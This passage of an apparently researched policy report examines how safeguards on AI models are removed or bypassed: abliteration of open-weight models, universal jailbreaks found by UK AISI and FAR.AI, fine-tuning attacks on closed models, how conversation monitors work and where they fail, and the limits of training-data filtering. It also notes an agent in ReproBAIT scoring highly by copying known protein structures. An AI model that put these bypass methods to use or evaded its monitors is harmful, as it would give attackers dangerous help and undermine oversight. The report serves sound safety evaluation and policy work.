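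Still, the study partly answers the third step of the argument, that institutes test a different version from the one people misuse. The institute tested the sort of altered model that a fraudster can download. It can repeat the test whenever a stronger one appears, although that model will already be public.

### Downloads and harm

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who made the abliteration program, told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which users had downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, but other sources also report large numbers. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026,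 up from about 600 in 2024. In July, the security company ThreatDown counted 22 million downloads in 30 days for models labelled as lacking safeguards.

The program sped up the release of uncensored models. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found that people published about 89 new ones per month before the program appeared in November 2025 and about 338 per month afterwards. Others then repackaged each model an average of 2.4 times, mostly into compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. These copies make deleting a model rather ineffective. One account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of those models still circulate.

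None of these numbers measures harm. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models, and the most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1. Mistral released this base model without safeguards, so there were none to remove, and developers use it as a starting point for all sorts of products. People also have legitimate reasons to want a model that never refuses. In the NPR article that Michigan Public carried, Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, said that such models help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Weidmann regards AI models as tools and objects to a handful of companies deciding what everyone may ask.

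The applications people build with the models are slightly better evidence. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the other 75% as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of the total. An AI model sorted the applications and no human checked the results, so the 25% is a rough estimate. A published application may also have hardly any users.

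Researchers from the security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for models that people were running. The OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), a machine-written summary, states that hackers are exploiting thousands of open models. A press report carried by LexisNexis, apparently about the same scan, more carefully describes "potentially illicit" uses and hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards. Hundreds of running models is far fewer than millions of downloads, but the scan could only find models connected to the internet, so it would miss any that someone ran privately on a laptop.

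Evidence from criminals is mixed. Particle.news' *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime* summarises research by three British universities on 97,895 discussions from underground forums. Criminals mostly used AI for simple, high-volume schemes such as romance scams and spam, and the "dark AI" services on sale rarely produced working malicious software. The study also found that the safeguards on major chatbots limited harmful answers, which suggests safeguards help while they remain in place. But the forums show only what criminals choose to discuss, and better open models may already have made the study out of date.

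The fraud study avoids the problem with download counts by measuring what a criminal could get from an altered model, but it doesn't measure how many criminals use one. For text models, nobody seems to have a good estimate of that number, largely because the models run where no company or government can see them.

The evidence of harm is much stronger for image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The image itself is the harm, and the offender needs no further skill, materials or accomplices to produce it. By contrast, a fraudster using a model still has to find and deceive a victim, and a terrorist with complete instructions still has to build the weapon.

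## Getting past safeguards on models that stay with their developer

Nobody outside the company can run an abliteration program on a closed model. A user who wants forbidden help has to find a jailbreak or, if the developer sells fine-tuning, use that service to try to train the refusals away. Both methods have worked, so the second step of the argument is true of closed models too. But the best safeguards now take experts hours to beat instead of minutes, and the developer can monitor attempts and fix the weaknesses they reveal.

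### From minutes to hours

The institutes worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests without being redesigned for each one. Tricking a model into one offensive sentence is easy and does little damage, but someone trying to grow a pathogen would need many accurate answers.

The UK AI Safety Institute announced its first published test results in May 2024 in its *Fourth progress report*. Simple attacks got past the safeguards of every model it tested.

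The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. Testers tried to get each to answer questions about misusing biology that its developer had trained it to refuse. For the earlier model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public, and it succeeded 98% of the time. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. The effort rose about fortyfold, and the institute expected a novice to need far longer than its experts. It had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

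Biology is one of the subjects companies defend best, so the comparison shows progress where they tried hardest. The institute also found large gaps between companies and between types of harmful request. Jailbreaking two recent models from different companies for biological misuse took 30 minutes for one and five hours for the other. Another model took five hours on biology but ten minutes on a different kind of harmful request. An open-weight model took 20 minutes, about as long as the less protected closed models. Keeping the weights private therefore does little by itself, but it lets a company add further layers of protection, which some companies have done much more than others.

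The institute found little sign that more capable models are better at resisting attacks. Models' scores on a standard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks in a public competition (R² = 0.097). In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, attributed the improvement in safeguards mainly to companies' effort and investment. Davies called hours of work a "pretty rough metric" and added that attackers had improved along with defenders. If so, the rise from minutes to hours understates how much the safeguards improved.

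The tests from 2026 fit this pattern. In February the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In the spring it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that finding it took six hours. Six hours is a poor result for a company trying to stop all misuse, but it suggests that strong defences had spread beyond biology.

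According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in the next model. It found them in every round of testing, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Unlike a criminal, the testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the rules it enforces and saw immediately which messages it flagged.

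OpenAI reported further progress in September. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial hacking prompts, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI generated the prompts with software designed to beat its earlier models. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help exploit software flaws, and it put mitigations in place. Astra is also much better at hacking than its predecessors, so a jailbreak for it would be more useful to a criminal.

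### Four models under the same attacks

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, has published the clearest comparison of companies' safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 360 harmful requests on five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They built 1,500 attacks from known techniques. Software made 1,000 of these by combining techniques at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

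| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

If each attempt costs *c* and a share *s* of random attempts yields a universal jailbreak, finding one costs about *c* ÷ *s* on average. For Grok, *s* was 63 ÷ 1,000, or about one attempt in 16. For the two models on which every attempt failed, *s* may still be above zero, because a true share as high as about 3 in 1,000 could still produce 1,000 failures. FAR.AI therefore gives $14,000 as a lower estimate of what an attacker would need to spend. It cautions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the figures apply to an attacker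 who uses its toolkit and are not market prices.

The counts are more likely to be too low than too high. Compared with human judges, the automated graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. In biology they missed 33%. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. This could explain why Grok 4.5 appeared to have no universal jailbreaks in biology. It probably doesn't explain the zeros for Claude and GPT, since attacks on earlier models from the same companies rarely produced any harmful answers in preliminary runs.

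GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. In the same month, OpenAI reported that the British institute had broken its defences in every round. The results are compatible because FAR.AI used fixed attacks, which do not change in response to the model's answers, while the institute's experts adapted theirs and had inside information. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks, which are more expensive, for later. Together, the tests suggest that the best safeguards stop people who rely on known tricks but not a skilled team with time and privileged access.

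### Fine-tuning services

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They needed ten harmful examples and less than $0.20, far less than it costs to do the same to the largest open-weight models today.

A company can respond by screening the examples customers upload, testing the altered model before anyone uses it, and filtering its answers. Screening works poorly if the examples look innocent. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, a 2025 paper from the British institute by Davies, Winsor and colleagues, found the existing defences ineffective, including those on OpenAI's service.

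The third step of the argument can therefore also be true of a closed model, because a customer who fine-tunes it ends up with a version that no institute tested. But the altered copy stays on the company's computers, so the company can delete it and nobody can post it online.

OpenAI also offers some customers fewer refusals without any fine-tuning. Its trusted access programmes for biology and cybersecurity apply much of what Wybitul proposed. Individuals verify their identity, organisations apply for their teams, and OpenAI keeps monitoring what they do. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of a software flaw under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under a setting for vetted defenders. It still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of hacking requests that the programme is not meant to cover. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities,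 such as a vetted account taken over by a criminal, among the threats it plans for. It requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use the setting.

### What the developer keeps after release

A company that runs its own model can keep filtering, banning users and patching after release, and can withdraw the model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to check each conversation for biology, chemistry or hacking. The classifier passes anything relevant to a second model, which blocks any answer it judges to break the rules. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, another classifier monitors the internal numbers the model produces as it writes. If they resemble the patterns that come before harmful content, the system pauses the answer while it runs a further check. OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account's conversations and can restrict or ban the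 user.

On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitors caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology material and 80.6% of the dangerous hacking material. Missing a fifth of the latter would be alarming if a single answer were enough for an attack. OpenAI argues that serious hacking with an AI model takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, each of which the monitors can block. If they catch each exchange with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of completing *n* exchanges unnoticed is

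(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *q* at only 5% and 50 exchanges, that chance is about 8%.

The weak assumption is that the monitor's chances of catching each exchange are independent. A universal jailbreak that gets past the monitor once will probably do so again, in which case the fiftieth exchange is hardly more likely to be caught than the second. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks partly for this reason. Its automated search for them used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks using the best jailbreak found, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With OpenAI's initial safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10%, and after further repairs it solved none. So a good jailbreak, unlike careless fine-tuning, may leave the model's ability almost intact, but a company that finds the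 jailbreak can make that jailbreak useless. The final result applies only to that jailbreak, and the institute was finding others.

Repairs also inconvenience honest users. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6's stricter hacking safeguards could interfere with legitimate work, and it let people retry blocked requests on a less capable model. Fixing a jailbreak also doesn't take back instructions that people have already obtained with it.

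### Weaknesses that institutes found and companies fixed

The best-documented fixes date from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic worked with the British and American institutes under voluntary agreements. That July, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two flaws CAISI found. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the computers it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

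The argument that users can undo safeguards by modifying a model hardly applies to this kind of fix, because the flaws endangered users themselves, who have no wish to remove the protection. Refusals are different because the user is the one trying to get past them.

The British institute worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025. It sent in more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, correcting how it enforced its rules and retraining its filters. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but that many alarms would probably have led it to ban an ordinary attacker before the attack was ready.

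Both institutes also tested the filters that Anthropic uses to catch jailbreaks. They found one weakness that let a user bypass the filters entirely, and Anthropic patched it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also describes a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks instead of one example. Such a redesign is more useful than a patch because an attacker can't get around it by slightly changing the old attack.

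These accounts come mainly from the companies, which chose what to publish and had reason to present the work as a success. The institutes endorsed the accounts. NIST credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the British institute directed readers to both companies' accounts. The fixes are specific enough to be believable, but nobody has published an estimate of how much misuse they prevented.

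The outcomes of later cases are less clear. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the institute got past those on GPT-5.5, but the institute could not confirm that the final version worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* attributes this to a configuration problem. The public may therefore have received different safeguards from the ones tested, much as the Ada Lovelace Institute had feared, although the changes were meant to improve them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the government institute reported before release, but the institute still expected more testing to find similar ones.

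### Whether one jailbreak is enough

A sceptic could still argue that an attacker needs only one jailbreak. Tests measure how long it takes someone to discover a jailbreak, but everyone else can then copy it in minutes. On this view, as long as experts keep finding new jailbreaks, increasing the time needed to find one from ten minutes to seven hours changes very little.

However, the more people use a jailbreak, the sooner the company is likely to notice it. If the company is paying attention, attackers will struggle to keep a widely shared jailbreak working for long. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of using them word for word because they expected companies to have patched the exact versions in wide circulation.

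How quickly a company fixes a jailbreak therefore matters as much as how hard the jailbreak is to find. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find and the company fixes it after a week, the attacker has done an hour of expert work for each day of use and must then start again. If the fix takes a year, that falls to just over a minute a day. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model does the work once and can use the result indefinitely, so even ten hours of work soon averages out to almost nothing per day.

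Detection also makes attacks harder, but less reliably. Developing an attack against a well-monitored model will probably get an account banned. A ban is a serious obstacle for someone with one account and a credit card in their own name, but a minor one for a criminal group with a supply of stolen accounts.

Sceptics are right that safeguards may not stop patient, well-funded attackers. A government's hacking unit could find a jailbreak, tell nobody and use it sparingly, and expert testing gives little reason to think that current safeguards would stop it. The objection is much weaker for people with little skill. OpenAI expects a novice working with dangerous pathogens to need repeated help as problems come up, so frequent refusals and bans could seriously set back the project even if the model answered some questions. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, had until recently been "fairly bearish"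 about defences against this kind of misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

A novice can also go to another company. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* accompanied a proposal for a minimum standard for safeguards, made partly because someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok. FAR.AI found that a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks on public forums and code-sharing sites in about fifteen minutes. When an institute helps OpenAI or Anthropic fix a weakness in its safeguards, it mainly protects the public from misuse that is only possible with that company's more capable models.

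## Safeguards designed to survive modification

Developers cannot repair an open-weight model once people have copied it, so its protection has to be in the weights from the start and survive any changes users make to them. If researchers could build such protection, the second step of the argument would become false. Researchers at the British institute are among those trying. Their most promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. This makes tampering much harder than it is with protections added after training, but an attacker with the right data can probably still undo the protection for less than $100 of computing.

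### Tamper resistance as a cost

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares evaluating these safeguards to rating a safe. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating specifies how much resistance a buyer can expect, without guaranteeing that nobody can open the safe.

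Tamper resistance is how hard a model's safeguards are to undo. Ordinary refusals have very little, since a free program can remove them in minutes. Developers have tried to improve on this by training a finished model to suppress what it knows about a subject, or by not teaching it the subject at all.

Like refusal training, suppression leaves much of the knowledge in the weights. Qi and colleagues examined two suppression defences, RepNoise and TAR, that had looked strong in their developers' tests. RepNoise tries to turn a model's internal numbers for harmful requests into random noise. Its developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps (weight updates) of fine-tuning.

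Qi and colleagues repeated the RepNoise test, changing only the order of the training examples. They ran the attack five times at each setting, and at two settings the most successful run made the model almost as harmful as one without the defence. TAR also failed when they reran the attacks its developers had used with different random seeds. Other small changes, such as using different fine-tuning software or reformatting the test questions, could also alter the results drastically.

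An attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best result, so a defence that usually works gives little protection. Qi and colleagues warn that durability tests "can easily mislead audiences" and advise developers to limit their claims to the attacks they have tested. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) suggests that newer defences have not solved the problem. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defence to hold up under outside testing withstood several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

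### Deep Ignorance

The best evidence for leaving knowledge out of a model comes from *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 study by the research group EleutherAI, the British institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers wanted a model that knew little about biological weapons, and they tested its knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology, such as which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original questions, so the researchers discarded any that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

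Their filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the sensitive topics. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then judge the rest. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

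The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on unfiltered data and others on filtered data. For the filtered models, they deleted everything the blocklist flagged from the data for the main stage of training. In a shorter final stage with more specialised text, they again deleted everything flagged for one filtered model, about 9% of the documents, but for another they deleted only the 5% that the classifier confirmed as sensitive. For comparison, they also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, a suppression method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

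Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well before any tampering. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test and showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the models were fairly weak for their size, so the study can't show how much the same filter would reduce a leading model's general abilities.

To test resistance to tampering, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the sensitive biology documents for 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens (words or word fragments). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not affect the filtered models. This is an advantage for businesses that adapt open models and want to keep their safeguards.

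Filtering was a much weaker safeguard when the prompt contained the missing information. In a test of 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking made the models resist this approach, but none of the defences resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

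*Deep Ignorance* points out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so a model that repeats its contents adds little. This is a fair reply when someone needs a single fact, but a weaker one when a novice needs help combining dozens of papers and working out why an experiment failed. Casper and colleagues note that nobody seems to have compared two large models on complex real tasks, one that knows a subject and one that doesn't but can search for information.

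The University of Oxford's (2025) announcement of the study quoted Stephen Casper, a lead author, as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is too strong, because the model readily used information in its prompt.

Other developers have reported weaker results. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This cut the model's score on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing and preserved its useful abilities. Casper and colleagues also cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. How well filtering works seems to depend heavily on the details of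 the filter, which developers rarely publish.

### Viruses and protein models

Biologists also use models trained on proteins instead of ordinary text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by guessing hidden amino acids in millions of known chains. It can then help predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. This is useful in medicine but could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release the weights of such models. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, explains that developers rely on filtering to prevent misuse.

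The British institute and its collaborators tested that safeguard in October 2026. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a widely used model called ESM-2, with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data. The researchers tested how well the models guessed hidden amino acids, predicted the effects of mutations, and identified which parts of a protein touch when it folds.

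Filtering out viral proteins weakened the models' predictions about viruses, and the effect was greater in larger models. Without a filter, going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.196. With a filter that removed all viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071, just over a third as much. For other proteins, the rise was almost the same with the filter (0.231) as without (0.232). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering also becomes more effective as ordinary language models grow.

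Most of the damage from filtering was to predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses, so its performance on them had further to fall.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences. Even in the largest model, restoring the lost ability to guess hidden amino acids cost only $47 to $79 in computing. Restoring its predictions of mutations cost about $16 to $23 at the same prices. An attacker without the viral sequences could also make some progress. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap with the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations, though only 33% on a separate set of tests.

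The cost of recovery rose with model size, roughly in proportion between the models with 650 million and 3 billion weights. If that continued, undoing the filter in a model a hundred times larger than the biggest one tested would cost perhaps $5,000 to $8,000, which could put off a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. This estimate is very rough, since Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and tested only one design.

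### Why the two studies seem to disagree

*Deep Ignorance* calls filtering tamper-resistant, while Maiwald and colleagues say it is not durable. The results are closer than this suggests. A standard estimate of the number of calculations needed to train a model is

6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. For the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, this gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 12.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

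Restoring the largest protein model took between 14 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 24 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations. The "tamper-resistant" model therefore withstood an attack that used slightly less computing than the one that defeated the "not durable" model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attack like the one in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50, and they treat 10,000 steps as roughly enough to recover what the filter removed.

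Most of the disagreement is therefore about what to compare the result with. A tenfold improvement on earlier defences is a real advance for researchers, but $50 is cheap for an attacker. *Deep Ignorance* largely accepts this, saying that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

The important difference is how easily an attacker can get the missing data. Most viral protein sequences are in public databases, so an attacker can download them. Good text for teaching a language model about biological weapons is harder to get. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the dataset project behind its tests cost over $200,000, and an attacker might struggle even more to assemble dangerous material. Filtering a language model's training data could therefore make an attack expensive for anyone who has to write or collect the material, even though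 the computing is cheap. The study's attack could not measure this expense, because the researchers already had the documents.

The kind of knowledge and how the studies measured it probably matter too. Fine-tuning a protein model on viral sequences trains it on almost the same task as the main test, predicting amino acids in other viral sequences. A language model trained on biology papers has to extract facts from prose and apply them to questions in a different form. That difference alone should make recovery easier in the protein study. Neither study measured how much its model would help someone cause harm.

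Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control who can get the models or the data. They found that filtering out some viral families had little effect on how the models performed on others, so the models seemed to need examples from a family to perform well on it. This makes data controls look more promising. But controls cannot recall sequences that are already public, so they would work best for new data.

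Filtering also can't help with models that are already available, because a developer has to do it before training. An attacker doesn't need to restore a filtered model's missing knowledge if an equally capable unfiltered model is on the same website.

### Rebuilding a tool from its description

A developer can withhold a biological tool or give it only to approved researchers. This protects the public only if other people can't build their own. Building one has usually taken a lot of expertise. For example, dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, which reproduced the protein-folding model AlphaFold2.

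In October 2026 the British institute and SecureBio tested whether AI agents could do this work (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026, *ReproBAIT*). They gave four coding agents the training data for a biological tool and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing it. The agents had 12 hours on one graphics chip and no internet access. Two of the three target tools were public: ProteinMPNN, which designs amino acid chains to fit a given protein shape, and RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. The third was an unnamed, non-public commercial tool for designing molecules.

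The table gives the average score over three attempts with the full paper, as a percentage of the original tool's score on one chosen measure.

| Agent | Commercial molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7 | 109.5 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5 | 90.5 | 99.6 (copied known structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9 | 76.7 | 18.2 |

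The average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool. Claude Fable 5 refused to take part, but refusals by closed models would not prevent this kind of work, because Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T are open-weight.

The agents achieved less than their scores suggest. The commercial tool's score measured the share of outputs that were chemically valid molecules, not whether they would be useful as drugs or poisons. No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools. GPT-5.6 Sol got its high score by looking up known proteins, and the structures from Claude's best attempts lacked a feature found in nearly all of the original tool's structures. The original training code also scored zero on the same limited hardware, so the failures may be due as much to the hardware as to the agents.

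The agents may also have been helped by memory. In 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild ProteinMPNN, an automated check found signs that agents were recalling details they hadn't been given. It found such signs in only three of the 24 attempts to rebuild the commercial tool. The commercial tool's result is therefore the better evidence that withholding a tool's code and weights may not be enough, although that tool was also the simplest to rebuild.

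ReproBAIT supplied the training data and did not test whether an agent could find and prepare it, which is the most important limitation for judging the threat. The result mainly shows that building the software is no longer much of an obstacle for simpler tools. Agents' coding ability also weakens tamper resistance. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may currently lack the skill to fine-tune a model, but Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify biological tools as well as build them. As computing gets cheaper and agents supply more of the skill, the remaining protection will depend increasingly on how hard the data is to get.

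### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering training data suits dangerous biology because the knowledge is fairly specialised. A model can write letters, answer history questions and even help with school biology without knowing how to make a virus spread more easily. Filtering suits hacking less well, because hacking draws on skills that the model needs for ordinary programming. An attacker looking for a security flaw reads code and works out what it will do with unexpected input, much as a programmer does when looking for bugs. A developer could delete every published account of a cyberattack and still leave most of that skill in place, and deleting the ordinary code as well would ruin the model for programmers.

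*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise facts from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. Details of a particular attack are facts of this kind, but skill at reading code is not. Casper and colleagues therefore list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also harming cyber defence.

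*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes placing a marker before hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them. In biology, the researchers could use general text to preserve the model's other abilities. In cybersecurity, harmless knowledge was so similar to the hazardous kind that the model tended to refuse questions about both, so the researchers had to add 4,173 other documents from the field to the 849 they had marked.

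More precise filters might reduce this problem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removes individual tokens, since unwanted material often appears inside otherwise useful documents. This could remove the instructions for an attack from a programming manual and leave the rest. But an attacker could paste those instructions into the prompt, and a model that is good at ordinary programming would probably be able to use them.

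## Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

No developer has yet built a safeguard that reliably still works after users modify the model, but an institute can remove the safeguards itself and measure what the model does without them. This mostly answers the third step of the argument, that the version an institute tests is not the version people misuse, but users may also make a model more capable with tools or data the testers did not have.

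### What each kind of test predicts

The British institute evaluated both the capabilities and the safeguards of GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. Digital Watch reported that in the capability evaluation, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The safeguard evaluation produced the universal jailbreak that took six hours to find.

If OpenAI had then published GPT-5.5's weights, attackers could have removed the refusals instead of looking for a jailbreak. The six-hour figure would have been useless, but the result of the simulated attack would still have been valid.

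AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls testing a model's capabilities after harmful fine-tuning "a crucial step" before an open-weight release. Testers who can only send questions and read the answers cannot run this test, so AISI recommends giving auditors full access to the model.

With a closed model, the version without safeguards is more dangerous than the one the public can use. Testing it is still worthwhile because the results show how much harm the safeguards have to prevent. That version is also close to what a successful jailbreaker would get, since the best jailbreak OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 Sol left nearly all of the model's hacking ability intact.

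### The safety gap

FAR.AI's researchers have tried to put a number on what removing safeguards changes. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as

*E* = *A* × *C*,

where *A* is the share of questions on hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly and *C* is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the difference in *E* before and after someone removes the safeguards.

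Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. After modification it answers 68% correctly and complies with 95%:

- before: 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035
- after: 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646

Almost all of the safety gap of 0.611 comes from compliance, which rose nineteenfold while knowledge hardly changed. A government could have predicted the modified model's knowledge score to within two percentage points from the original score, but it could have inferred almost nothing about the modified model from the original compliance rate.

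Dombrowski and colleagues found much the same in real models. They tested five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, and removed the safeguards by abliteration or by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They could not run abliteration on the largest model. Biology knowledge scores ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed them. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while modified versions complied with up to 95%.

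The gap was wider for larger models because they contained more knowledge. At 95% compliance, the smallest model's *E* would be about 0.52 and the largest's about 0.81. With the safeguards on, *E* was below 0.05 for all but one model, so most would have appeared about equally harmless in tests of the released versions.

The product leaves out a lot. Ideally, *A* would measure how often the model is right when it answers a dangerous request. Dombrowski and colleagues could not safely publish a set of such requests with correct answers, so they measured knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that *E* will be too high if models do worse on dangerous requests than on these questions.

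Guessing also inflates *E*. A model that knew nothing would get about a quarter of the four-option questions right, so at 95% compliance its *E* would be 0.24 even though it could offer no help. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same biology test, which makes the smallest Llama's 55% look much less impressive.

A multiple-choice score can also miss damage to a model's writing. Fine-tuning usually lowered the Llamas' scores for the quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though abliteration caused almost no loss. *E* doesn't measure whether a model can carry out a long task, or whether its user could obtain the materials for a weapon. It is useful for comparing versions of a model but is a poor estimate of harm.

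### OpenAI's attack on its own model

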